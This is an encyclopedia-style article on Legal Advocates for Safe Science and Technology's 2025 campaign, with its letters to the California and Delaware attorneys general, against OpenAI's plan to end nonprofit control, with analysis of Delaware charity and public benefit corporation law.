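# Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and OpenAI's for-profit restructuring

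## OpenAI's nonprofit control, the December 2024 plan and the founding of LASST

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is an American nonprofit that uses legal advocacy to make new technology safer. In 2025 it took a leading part in a dispute over control of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A charity had controlled OpenAI's business from the start, and in December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to end that control. LASST and its allies asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the two states with legal authority over the charity, to stop the plan.

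### The charity and its purpose

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a research laboratory. It was legally a single entity, OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit corporation based in San Francisco. The nonprofit still exists and, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, has been called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025.

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so it has a public founding document called a certificate of incorporation. The most important clause in a charity's certificate is its statement of purpose, and the nonprofit has had two. The first, which OpenAI (2025) quoted in its answer to a lawsuit by Musk, was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and it included a statement that the technology would benefit the public. The nonprofit adopted the second in 2020. Host Rob Wiblin read it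 out in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a November 2025 podcast episode with LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer. The purpose is now "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", which OpenAI calls its mission. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The certificate adds that the corporation is "not organized for the private gain of any person". It irrevocably dedicates the nonprofit's property to these purposes and forbids giving any of its income or assets to a director, an officer or any other private person.

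The newer wording is harder to satisfy with money alone. A rich foundation could have met the 2015 wording by paying for AI research. The 2020 wording also allows for funding research, but as a means of making sure that AGI turns out well for everyone, whoever builds it. OpenAI had already said much the same in its 2018 Charter, which states the principles by which it pursues the mission. Under the Charter, the mission counts as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps someone else to build safe and beneficial AGI. The Charter also contains a "stop-and-assist" commitment, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if the project has the right values and comes close to AGI first. The Charter also states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest, and directors of an ordinary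 company owe theirs to the company and its shareholders.

### How the nonprofit controlled the business

By 2019 the nonprofit had raised about $130 million in donations. OpenAI told the court that its leaders estimated that developing AGI would cost $10 billion, mostly because the best results kept coming from more computing power. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a commercial company that could offer investors and employees a share of its profits (*OpenAI LP*, 2019). The company began as a limited partnership and later became a limited liability company (the LLC).

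The nonprofit controlled the LLC through a wholly owned manager company, OpenAI GP LLC, which had the power to run it. The nonprofit's directors were therefore in charge of the business, which gave them more control than a majority shareholder, who only elects a board to manage it. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in the LLC without getting a vote on the nonprofit's board.

An LLC's operating agreement is a contract that sets out who manages the company and what they owe to whom. Under OpenAI's agreement, the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The full agreement is not public, so outsiders could not check exactly which management powers the nonprofit held. Not For Private Gain (2025), the coalition through which LASST wrote to the attorneys general, had to quote the agreement from OpenAI's website. In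 the published extracts, OpenAI warned investors that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to make one, and that they would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

Unlike an ordinary donation, the investment could pay very well. Each investor's return was limited by a profit cap, and any money above it went to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the cap for the first investors at 100 times their investment and said it expected lower multiples in later rounds. The nonprofit had a claim on the surplus, but only after investors had made very large returns. Rose Chan Loui, who heads the center for philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, calculated on 80,000 Hours in 2024 that a hundredfold return on Microsoft's $10 billion would be $1 trillion.

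In May 2023 Altman, in *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, presented the arrangement to senators as a set of safeguards. Not For Private Gain (2025) later built much of its April letter around them:

- The nonprofit was the principal entity in the structure and fully controlled the commercial company.
- Each director had to perform his or her fiduciary duties in furtherance of the mission, with humanity and not OpenAI's investors as the principal beneficiary.
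- A majority of the board was independent, and independent directors held no equity in OpenAI.
- Binding legal commitments capped the profits of investors and employees, and the nonprofit kept all the value left over.
- AGI was reserved to the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft had no rights to it, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached it.

These protections were not equally strong. The independence test considered only equity. Altman held none, but he had other interests in OpenAI's partners, as Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours. Control was the strongest protection, at least on paper. In an October 2022 text message, Altman had described the structure as one that "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". In November 2023 the board used a lesser power and dismissed him as chief executive. Virtually all of OpenAI's employees took his side, and he got the job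 back. The directors had the legal power to overrule the business, but very little practical support when they used it. The nonprofit reported about $19 million in assets for 2022, and by late 2024 the business it controlled was valued at more than $150 billion.

### The plan of 27 December 2024

Investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in a 2024 funding round, on terms that gave it two years to restructure or return the money. On 27 December that year, OpenAI (2024) set out its restructuring plan in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*.

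The LLC would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. By default, a PBC's directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company's conduct affects. Chan Loui summarized this as allowing the company to do something other than maximize profit, which is far from a binding duty to do good. OpenAI's PBC would issue ordinary shares, adopt the mission as its public benefit, and "run and control OpenAI's operations and business".

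The nonprofit would hold shares in the PBC in place of its interest in the LLC, at a valuation set by independent financial advisers. It would hire its own leadership and staff and pursue charitable work "in sectors such as health care, education, and science". OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would be one of the best-resourced in history.

The case for the plan was mostly about capital. Large companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and OpenAI said that investors who wanted to back it at that scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, added that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the structure, while Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion on AI in a single year and Google $75 billion. OpenAI argued that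 if it fell behind, AGI would go to companies with no charitable mission. OpenAI had a stake in the outcome, but the refund terms partly support its claim about investors, who would be unlikely to negotiate a right to get their money back if they did not care about the structure.

OpenAI also justified the plan on the grounds that the existing structure kept the directors from directly considering the interests of the people who would finance the mission, and made it hard for the nonprofit to do more than control the business. The first of these limits was essentially the purpose of the 2019 safeguards.

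OpenAI disliked the word "conversion". It told the court that Musk was promoting a false claim, and Altman repeated the point to a Senate committee in May 2025. *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing*, published by the senator's office, quotes him as saying, "We never planned to have the nonprofit convert into anything." That is accurate but incomplete. The nonprofit would have survived and been very rich, but it would have lost the management of the business, which was the first safeguard on Altman's 2023 list. Critics soon argued that no amount of money could make up for that loss. The December post also did not mention what would happen to the profit caps. Ordinary shares normally have none, and Weiss (2026), a law review article on the capped-profit structure, notes reports that the caps would be removed.

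### Who could stop it

A company's shareholders can sue directors who betray them. A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries (in OpenAI's case, all of humanity) are usually too many and too scattered to act for themselves. State law therefore has a public official act for them. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The Delaware Supreme Court described the duty to be enforced in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), holding that those who control a charitable corporation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets".

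Private people find it much harder to bring such a suit. Musk applied to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, for relator status, which would have let him sue in the state's name. Bonta refused, and OpenAI promptly informed the federal court in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

Delaware and California both had authority over the nonprofit. It was incorporated in Delaware, so that state's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, could police how its directors governed it. Its headquarters and most of its assets were in California, and Bonta's concern was that those assets stay in charitable use. Neither official supervises an ordinary company's choices between profit and purpose. As Whitmer pointed out on 80,000 Hours, they could oversee OpenAI's business only because the nonprofit managed it. The December plan would therefore have reduced the regulators' power as well as the nonprofit's.

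Jennings had opened a review on 9 October 2024, when news of a restructuring first broke. Later that year, Chan Loui said on 80,000 Hours that Delaware had written to OpenAI about the need for a review and that OpenAI had said it would cooperate. Jennings then told the federal judge in Musk's lawsuit about the review in an amicus brief (a filing by a non-party), while the judge was considering whether to halt the restructuring. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported the brief on 2 January.

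Press reports suggested that OpenAI needed permission from both attorneys general to restructure. Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, a Reuters story from April 2025, said that California "needs to approve" the change. Whitmer believed that neither attorney general had to approve the deal in advance, but that both could sue to stop it.

California's statutes favor Whitmer's reading. Under the general rule, in Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5913*, a nonprofit needs only to give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets outside the usual course of its activities. The legislature explicitly required approval for nonprofits that run hospitals and similar facilities, which must obtain the attorney general's written consent, according to SLIHCQ Database's *Cal. Corp. Code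 §§ 5913 through 5930*. The notice rule may not even have applied to a Delaware charity, since a neighboring provision, in Public.Law's *CA Corp Code Section 5920*, expressly covers out-of-state nonprofits, but only those that run health facilities.

Delaware's practice supports the same conclusion. Jennings's review ended in October 2025 with a "Statement of No Objection", which sounds more like a decision not to sue than a license.

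In practice the difference was smaller than it looks. OpenAI had promised investors a new structure by a deadline, and by April 2025 a $40 billion funding round depended on completing it by the end of the year. A lawsuit from either state could have delayed the restructuring past that date, even if the state eventually lost. An attorney general with no formal veto could therefore still set conditions if the threat to sue was believable.

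### LASST and Tyler Whitmer

Whitmer, a former commercial litigator at the trial firm Quinn Emanuel, founded LASST in 2024. LASST works mainly on catastrophic risks from advanced AI and biotechnology, through the US courts and public advocacy. It writes amicus briefs, follows cases that may set precedents, files public records requests and reads corporate filings. In one search of such records, it found that Musk's AI company, xAI, was no longer a public benefit corporation, although xAI had told the public and at least one court otherwise. In biotechnology, it brought together virologists and epidemiologists to support briefs in lawsuits over the origins of COVID-19, aiming to deter dangerous research on enhanced pathogens.

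LASST's work on OpenAI began in Musk's lawsuit. On 27 December 2024, the date of OpenAI's post, Whitmer signed the *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) as counsel for Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for safe AI. LASST helped to write the brief, which supported only Musk's request for an order to halt the restructuring and did not address his quarrel with Altman. It argued that the public had its own interest in keeping AGI under a charity with a legal duty to put safety first. The court accepted both this brief and Delaware's, according to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a commentary on the case. But an amicus can only advise a judge on somebody else's lawsuit, and in the spring of 2025 LASST and Encode took their case to the two officials who could sue on the public's behalf.

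## The April 2025 letter asking the attorneys general to stop the plan

Page Hedley, Sunny Gandhi and Tyler Whitmer wrote most of the 25-page letter, according to Obsolete's April 2025 news report *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*. Hedley was a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, Gandhi was Encode's political director, and Whitmer signed for LASST. They sent the letter to Bonta and Jennings on 17 April 2025. Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that they published it on 23 April and also shared it with the nonprofit's board.

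More than 30 people signed the letter. Ten of them, including Hedley, had worked at OpenAI. Three were Nobel laureates: the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. Law professors also signed, including Lucian Bebchuk and Lawrence Lessig of Harvard. In a separate statement, Hinton welcomed an effort "that does not involve Elon Musk" to hold OpenAI to its mission.

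Earlier that month, more than 50 California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups had also petitioned Bonta to halt the plan. Goldman noted that they focused on getting the nonprofit a fair price for what it gave up. Hedley, Gandhi and Whitmer argued that the nonprofit should not sell control at any price.

### From the mission to the limits of the board's powers

The argument starts with the wording of the nonprofit's certificate, which says the nonprofit's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain treated building AGI as only one way to do that. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had made the same point in 2019: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." Delaware courts read a certificate much as they read a contract and look beyond its plain meaning only if the text is ambiguous.

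In its answer to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI stressed a sentence from the Charter about needing to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any effect. The coalition quoted and accepted the same sentence, but disagreed with OpenAI about which goal should give way when staying at the frontier makes AGI more dangerous. The Charter's stop-and-assist commitment settles at least one such case, because it requires OpenAI to stop competing.

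Control of the company was the nonprofit's main tool for pursuing this mission. Directors who run the company can hold back a dangerous model and decide what happens to AGI once it exists. The coalition suggested that they might subsidize access to AGI or even hand it over to a government body. The coalition argued that OpenAI had promised to meet a higher standard and had benefited from that promise. It did not claim that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly.

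If control is the main tool for achieving the purpose, giving up control threatens that purpose. To argue what legally follows, the coalition relied on the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). That case began as a family quarrel over a charity, the F.M. Kirby Foundation. Delaware's attorney general joined it to challenge a 1985 deal in which the foundation swapped its shares in the Alleghany Corporation, its largest asset by far, for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. All four of the foundation's directors held Alleghany stock, so they had an interest on both sides of the deal.

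The court limited directors' powers based on their special duty to advance a charity's goals. An action that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is ultra vires, meaning outside the corporation's legal powers.

The coalition quoted the rule accurately, but the case is less helpful than the quotation suggests. Just before the quoted passage, the court said that judges cannot second-guess the wisdom of facially valid decisions by a charity's directors. The attorney general also lost, because the court found the swap fair. He had wanted the court to apply trust law, which almost forbids trustees to make deals in which they have a personal interest, but the court applied the more flexible corporate law. To stop OpenAI's plan, Jennings would have needed to show that it threatened the mission, not just that it was unwise, and the directors said that the mission would suffer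 more if OpenAI ran short of money.

Under *Oberly*, directors with a personal stake in a deal must prove that it is entirely fair to the charity. If independent directors approve the deal, the attorney general bears the burden of proof, but the directors' approval has no legal force if the deal poses "a clear threat to the charitable purpose". The coalition therefore asked which OpenAI directors had taken part in the decision and whether any of them would receive equity in the PBC, neither of which outsiders knew.

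On its facts, though, *Oberly* was an easier case for the directors than OpenAI's would have been. The Kirby foundation held investments and gave away the profits, and the Delaware Supreme Court observed that exchanging one portfolio for another of similar value did not substantially affect that purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit managed a business, and the December plan would have turned it into a shareholder that makes grants, much like the Kirby foundation. A court could well see that as a change of purpose.

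In a footnote, the coalition cited a closer case, from Pennsylvania in 2002. The Hershey charitable trust wanted to sell its controlling interest in Hershey Foods, and the state's attorney general sued to stop the sale. The court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate. The ruling is an example of a court refusing to treat control as just another asset, though it does not bind Delaware judges.

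### What control was worth

OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would be extremely rich and would work on health care, education and science. The coalition replied that these were good causes but not the nonprofit's purpose, and cited a California ruling that a charity can use contributions only for the purposes for which it received them. It asked the attorneys general to imagine a nonprofit dedicated to the safe development of nuclear technology that sold control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other charitable work. Money can buy some influence over AI, but the coalition argued that no sum could buy as much as the nonprofit already had.

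The comparison slightly overstates OpenAI's position, because the Manhattan Project had no domestic competitor, while OpenAI had several that could overtake it if it slowed down for safety. Obsolete raised this objection and suggested that a truly independent nonprofit with $150 billion might do more for the mission by lobbying for binding safeguards on every AI company. This is a good objection to the claim that no price could be enough, but it does little to support the December plan, which offered neither that independence nor such lobbying.

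As a fallback, the coalition argued that the nonprofit might receive nothing for giving up control. OpenAI said the nonprofit would exchange its "current economic interest" in the LLC for shares in the PBC. An economic interest is a claim on profits, which the nonprofit already owned. If that claim was worth $30 billion and the nonprofit received $30 billion in shares, it would be as rich as before but would no longer run the company.

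Buyers usually pay extra for a controlling stake. OpenAI had promised a fair valuation by independent advisers, who could have included an amount for control, so the coalition was right to say only that the nonprofit "might" get nothing for it. But OpenAI had not published a value for control or explained how any such amount would serve the mission better than control did.

### OpenAI's reasons and the replies

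OpenAI's main reason for restructuring was the cost of competing. It told the court that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took 67 times as much computing power as training GPT-3 had three years earlier. Its rivals could attract investors and skilled staff with ordinary shares, while OpenAI could offer only capped interests, which were less familiar. OpenAI argued that if a court halted the restructuring, companies that did not share its mission would benefit.

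Not For Private Gain answered that a competitive advantage helps the mission only if humanity is better off when OpenAI reaches AGI first. It gave reasons to doubt this, mostly from press reports. OpenAI had cut back its safety testing and rushed some of it to meet a release date. It had promised 20% of its computing power to the team working on AGI safety but had not delivered it. It had lobbied privately against regulation that it supported publicly. The most important difference between OpenAI and its rivals was OpenAI's legal duty to humanity, which the plan would remove from the business.

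This is the coalition's best reply, because it uses OpenAI's own argument against the plan. However, all the listed failings happened while the nonprofit was in control, which suggests that its control was less effective in practice than on paper. The coalition addressed this in a footnote, arguing that the remedy for a neglected duty is to enforce it.

OpenAI also said that investors wanted a simpler capital structure, and cited the refund terms of its recent funding rounds as evidence. The coalition asked what this had to do with nonprofit control. Profit caps complicate what an investor can earn, but OpenAI could change them and leave the nonprofit in charge. OpenAI's only public reason for ending that control was that the directors could not directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. The coalition pointed out that the directors could already do so whenever it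 served the mission, but could not favor investors at the mission's expense.

Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago finance professor who signed the letter, doubted that even the profit caps hindered fundraising. He told Obsolete readers in a supplemental statement that a cap of 100 times the money invested "does not really constrain" it. That is plausible for the first investors, but OpenAI had said it expected lower caps in later rounds.

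In April 2025, outsiders could not tell whether investors would have stayed away if the nonprofit had kept control, because most of the funding terms were private. Later evidence favors the coalition, because it concerns the financial terms of investment rather than who ran the company. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* made a second payment of up to $30 billion depend on OpenAI's recapitalizing its "economic waterfall", the order in which a company pays out its profits. In its letter to Bonta on 15 May, OpenAI blamed investors' refusals on its inability to offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests".

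OpenAI had already announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, responded that "nothing has really changed", as NBC DFW reported. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* records the last payment on 26 December 2025.

SoftBank was only one investor, and OpenAI has not named the ones who declined. SoftBank may also have been calm because the revised plan differed little from the original. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, a commentary on OpenAI's May letter, treats investors' acceptance of the revised plan as a sign of this. If so, investors might still have refused to accept a nonprofit that used its control.

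The coalition also expected an argument about China. OpenAI had told the White House's science and technology office that American AI needed to prevail over AI built by the Chinese Communist Party. The coalition replied that OpenAI was not the only American company at the frontier, and that if an American victory was essential, the nonprofit could give its computing power, staff and technology to another company or to the US government. It added that a profit-driven OpenAI might even work against the national interest, as it thought Nvidia was doing by lobbying for looser controls on chip exports to China.

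This reply works only if some competitor qualifies for help under the Charter, whose commitment covers projects that share OpenAI's values and take safety seriously. OpenAI had not said whether it thought any competitor did, and the coalition included that question in its list for the attorneys general.

In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the nonprofit would be stronger and that the PBC would resemble Anthropic and xAI, "except that they do not support a nonprofit". The spokesperson did not explain why the nonprofit had to give up control. The spokesperson also said that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic, but the coalition replied that none of the signatories did.

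### Six safeguards

The coalition compared the existing structure with the December plan on six safeguards. All six were in place at the time, at least formally, and most came from Altman's 2023 testimony.

| Safeguard | Would it survive the plan? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mission primacy: the mission comes before profit whenever the two conflict | No | A PBC's directors must also consider shareholders' financial interests |
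| Leaders have a fiduciary duty to the mission, and the attorneys general can enforce it | No | The duty binds the nonprofit's directors, who would no longer run the business |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Rumored no | Press reports that recent investors had made removal of the cap a condition |
| The board has an independent majority | Unknown | OpenAI had not commented on the PBC's board |
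| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No by default | The PBC would presumably own what it built |
| The stop-and-assist commitment | Unknown | OpenAI had not said whether the PBC would honor the Charter |

The coalition had strong grounds for saying that the plan would end mission primacy and the enforceable duty. Delaware's default rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs) would lead to both losses unless OpenAI wrote something stronger into the new company's certificate of incorporation. Under those rules, only shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and they would have a financial reason to push it toward profit.

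The other four answers were based on press reports or on OpenAI's silence. Newspapers had reported, for example, that OpenAI and Microsoft were discussing an end to the contract term that denied Microsoft access to AGI. Altman denied rumors that he would receive a 7% stake in the PBC. The coalition could show that OpenAI had not promised to keep these four safeguards, but not that it would drop them.

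### What the coalition asked for

Not For Private Gain listed 13 questions for the attorneys general to put to OpenAI, covering many of the gaps. They concerned the board's reasons, the directors' interests and the details of the plan. One was what had changed between May 2023, when Altman praised the safeguards to senators, and September 2024, by which time they had become obstacles. Another was how much OpenAI had internally estimated the profits above the cap would be worth.

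The coalition mainly asked the attorneys general to stop the planned restructuring and preserve nonprofit control, the primacy of the mission, the profit caps, the stop-and-assist commitment and the nonprofit's ownership of AGI. It also wanted directors and "parties with a special interest" to be able to enforce the duty to the mission, so that the public would not depend entirely on two elected officials.

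It did not think that keeping the old structure would be enough. The safeguards had been in force when OpenAI's management set out to remove them, and the board had gone along. The coalition therefore asked for a stronger board:

- A majority of directors should have no direct or indirect personal interest in the business, whether or not they hold equity.
- The board should have enough expertise to recognize when the company is acting against the mission.
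- It should have its own staff and budget, because it oversees a company with thousands of employees and a valuation of $300 billion.
- Management should report possible conflicts with the mission regularly and answer directors' questions promptly and in detail.
- The attorneys general should remove any director found to have undermined the integrity of the restructuring decision, and they or an independent body should oversee the reforms.

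*Oberly* supports some of this, since the Delaware Supreme Court said that courts have the power and duty to remove a "faithless fiduciary" from a charity. But the attorney general in that case had also asked for new independent directors, and the court expressed reservations about that request before rejecting his claim. A lawsuit was therefore an uncertain way to get the board a budget, staff or better information. Bonta and Jennings had a better chance of getting those in a settlement while OpenAI still needed them not to sue.

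## OpenAI's revised plan of May 2025 and LASST's reply

OpenAI changed its plan less than three weeks after the coalition wrote to the attorneys general. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. Bret Taylor, the chair of the nonprofit's board, wrote that the directors had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of both attorneys general.

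Much of the December plan remained. The LLC would still become a PBC with the same mission as the nonprofit, which would be "a large shareholder". The announcement also made clear that the profit caps would be removed and everyone would hold ordinary stock.

Altman gave his reasons in a letter to employees. He wrote that making AI available to everyone already required hundreds of billions of dollars and might one day require trillions. He also argued that the caps had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This argument is weaker than it looks, because a high cap costs investors nothing unless profits are enormous, and competition makes enormous profits less likely. Investors who cared about the caps presumably thought such profits were still possible. Altman's other reason, that ordinary stock is simpler, is more convincing.

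Taylor called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*, and Altman said investors were happy to keep funding the company. Fortune (2025) reported that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors and that the two boards would probably have the same members at first. Taylor declined to say how large the nonprofit's stake would be.

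According to Frazier's *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (2025), the coalition sent its reply to Bonta and Jennings on 12 May and published it on 15 May. Only five people signed this time: Hedley, Whitmer, Vivian Dong of LASST, Nathan Calvin of Encode, and Michael Dorff of UCLA's law school, who had written a book on public benefit corporations. Whitmer explained the letter in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded on 13 May, *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)*.

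Not For Private Gain (2025) wrote that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction" and praised the board for responding to outside concerns, but found the plan "identical in most respects to the original proposal". The only announced difference was that the nonprofit would have "control". Because OpenAI had not defined the word, the coalition assessed what would happen if OpenAI promised nothing more and formed a default PBC, one whose certificate of incorporation added nothing to Delaware's standard rules. It assumed that the nonprofit would at least be able to elect the board, although Bloomberg had reported that the nonprofit's power to fire directors was still undecided.

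The coalition mostly set aside the profit caps and the ownership of AGI, but warned that giving them up could transfer extraordinary wealth and power from the public to investors. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that he had never seen OpenAI estimate the present value of the profits above the caps. He thought the attorneys general had the power to make sure the nonprofit got a fair price for those profits.

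### Why choosing the directors was not enough

The LLC's operating agreement put the mission first, the nonprofit could make the company comply, and the attorneys general could exercise authority over the company through the nonprofit. The coalition argued that a default PBC would weaken each of these protections.

The coalition's argument started with the directors' duties. Anyone who joins a PBC's board takes on the duties of a PBC director, whoever chose them. Section 365(a) of Delaware's corporation law, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, requires directors to balance profit against the public benefit. If the nonprofit dismissed PBC directors for putting profit first, their successors would have the same duty and face the same facts. The coalition argued in a footnote that the successors might have to make the same choice, even if they expected to lose their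 seats for it. Putting the same people on both boards would not solve the problem, because they would have to follow different rules on each.

80,000 Hours went further in its written introduction to the interview, claiming that by default PBC directors "cannot legally prioritise public interest over profits", even if they and the controlling shareholder want to. The statute does not support this. Under section 365(b), directors satisfy their duties to the company and its stockholders if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors with no personal conflict who studied the evidence that a model was dangerous could block its release at great cost to shareholders and still pass that test.

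Section 365(c) also protects directors who have no conflict of interest. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, their failure to balance competing interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules on directors' personal liability and legal costs. Directors may not ignore shareholders' interests altogether, but they can give the public benefit much more weight in a particular decision.

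This also weakens the coalition's footnote, because the replacement directors could lawfully reach a different decision. But the main objection still holds, because the same leeway protects directors who weigh the danger against the revenue and release the model. The default rules would allow the PBC's directors to favor the mission, while the LLC's operating agreement required the company to put it first. Under Section 365(b), a PBC's public benefit also creates no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, so the PBC's directors would not owe humanity the special duty that the nonprofit's directors owed.

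The coalition next objected that a controlling shareholder does not run a company. It quoted the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Weinstein Enterprises v. Orloff* (2005), under which shareholders can normally elect directors, sometimes remove them, and accept or reject fundamental transactions that the directors propose. A majority of the votes "does not in itself place a shareholder in a position of active control". Whitmer compared the LLC to a machine with the nonprofit's hand on the lever, and a default PBC to one where the nonprofit only chooses whose hand is on the lever. The nonprofit would not even choose the chief executive, because the PBC's board hires and fires that person.

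Finally, the attorneys general would lose much of their power over the PBC. Unless it committed a crime, they could act on it only through the nonprofit. If the nonprofit could not make the PBC follow the mission, the attorneys general could not do so by pressuring the nonprofit.

That would leave enforcement to shareholders. Under section 367, people who sue over the balancing duty must together own at least 2% of the company's shares, which at OpenAI's valuation of $300 billion were worth about $6 billion. Shareholders of a listed company can qualify with shares worth $2 million, but OpenAI was not listed. The nonprofit would almost certainly have met the threshold, and the attorneys general could have pressed it to sue. But courts usually defer to directors' business decisions, and the test in section 365(b) is lenient.

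According to the coalition, no shareholder had enforced a PBC's public benefit in any reported case since Delaware created the form in 2013. That may only mean that hardly anyone had tried, so it is weaker evidence against shareholder enforcement than a series of defeats would be. By contrast, the attorneys general's powers over the nonprofit were already influencing OpenAI's plans.

### An unsafe model about to be released

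Whitmer illustrated the difference with the example of a model that appears unsafe but is about to go on sale. Under the LLC, the nonprofit's directors could forbid the release without persuading another board, and their duty to the mission would require them to act if the release threatened it. If they did nothing, either attorney general could sue to enforce that duty, and could do so before the release if warned early enough.

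In a default PBC, the board would make the decision. It could stop the release in time, but the law would not require it to put safety before revenue. If the board went ahead, the nonprofit could try to change the directors' minds. If it had the power to remove directors, it could also replace them and hope that the new board would act before the release date. How quickly it could replace them would depend on voting rules that OpenAI had not published.

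The nonprofit could also sue as a shareholder, but Whitmer expected such a suit to come after the model's release and possibly take years. A court can award money or order a company to change its conduct, but it may be unable to reverse the harm from a model already in use. The attorneys general could ask whether the nonprofit's directors had used their votes properly but could not directly challenge the PBC's decision.

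The example assumes that the nonprofit's directors would notice the danger and be willing to act. The LLC structure gave them the power to act but did not ensure that they would use it, and in November 2023 they dismissed Altman and then backed down. With a default PBC, however, even a determined nonprofit board might act too late.

### The remedies and Delaware law

The coalition wanted the PBC's certificate of incorporation to say that directors and officers owe their primary duty to the mission and the Charter, ahead of every other interest, including the shareholders'. OpenAI would also have to make this duty enforceable, either by giving the nonprofit strong powers over the PBC or by setting up an outside enforcer. The coalition did not ask the attorneys general to forbid a PBC.

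Unlike the LLC's operating agreement, a certificate is public. Whitmer pointed out that investors therefore could not later complain that the stop-and-assist commitment had surprised them. Writing the Charter into the certificate would also give it more legal force than it had as a text on OpenAI's website incorporated into the operating agreement.

It is less clear whether a certificate can make the mission supreme. The coalition cited section 102(b)(1) of Delaware's corporation law, which allows a certificate to regulate the powers of directors and stockholders as long as its provisions don't contradict state law. But section 365(a) of that law requires a PBC's board to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of others affected by the company's conduct, and the company's public benefit. In a footnote to its letter, the coalition called for the mission to have "absolute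 priority over profit". The day after the coalition sent the letter, Rob Wiblin asked Whitmer whether such a clause would end the balancing. Whitmer answered that "there would have to be some balancing".

Whitmer, who stressed that he was not a corporate lawyer, suggested a clause that would give the mission much more weight than other interests, especially in critical decisions such as whether a new model was safe to release. He warned that shareholders could challenge the clause in court and that there was very little case law to help predict the result. A clause limited to safety decisions would probably be easier to defend than one that put the mission first in everything, since directors would still balance the usual interests in other decisions. But the narrower clause would protect less of what the LLC's agreement had covered.

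Strong nonprofit powers would avoid some of this uncertainty. The coalition asked that the nonprofit have at least the powers in the LLC's agreement, including the power to fire the PBC's directors and executives, and that OpenAI protect these powers from later amendment or dilution. If the nonprofit could also block a release, its directors could make that decision under their own duty to the mission, which the attorneys general could enforce, instead of relying on the PBC's directors to strike the right balance. This proposal is therefore the most promising, although outsiders could not see the full agreement it would use as a minimum. Whitmer doubted that the attorneys general could force OpenAI to publish the agreement, but expected it to become public if Musk's lawsuit went to trial.

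The outside enforcer was a fallback in case the attorneys general lost their authority over OpenAI. Whitmer said it would need to be independent of OpenAI, have a reason to protect the public, and have enough money to fight one of the world's largest companies. Wiblin doubted that anyone could replace the attorneys general. Whitmer shared the concern and suggested that the attorneys general might keep some role alongside a private enforcer.

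Section 367 is another obstacle. An enforcer with less than 2% of the shares could not sue over the balancing duty and would need a separate legal right, perhaps under a contract. Section 366 expressly allows a certificate to require public reports and third-party certification. These would make it easier to see how a PBC treats its public benefit, but they could not stop a release.

### OpenAI's letter to California

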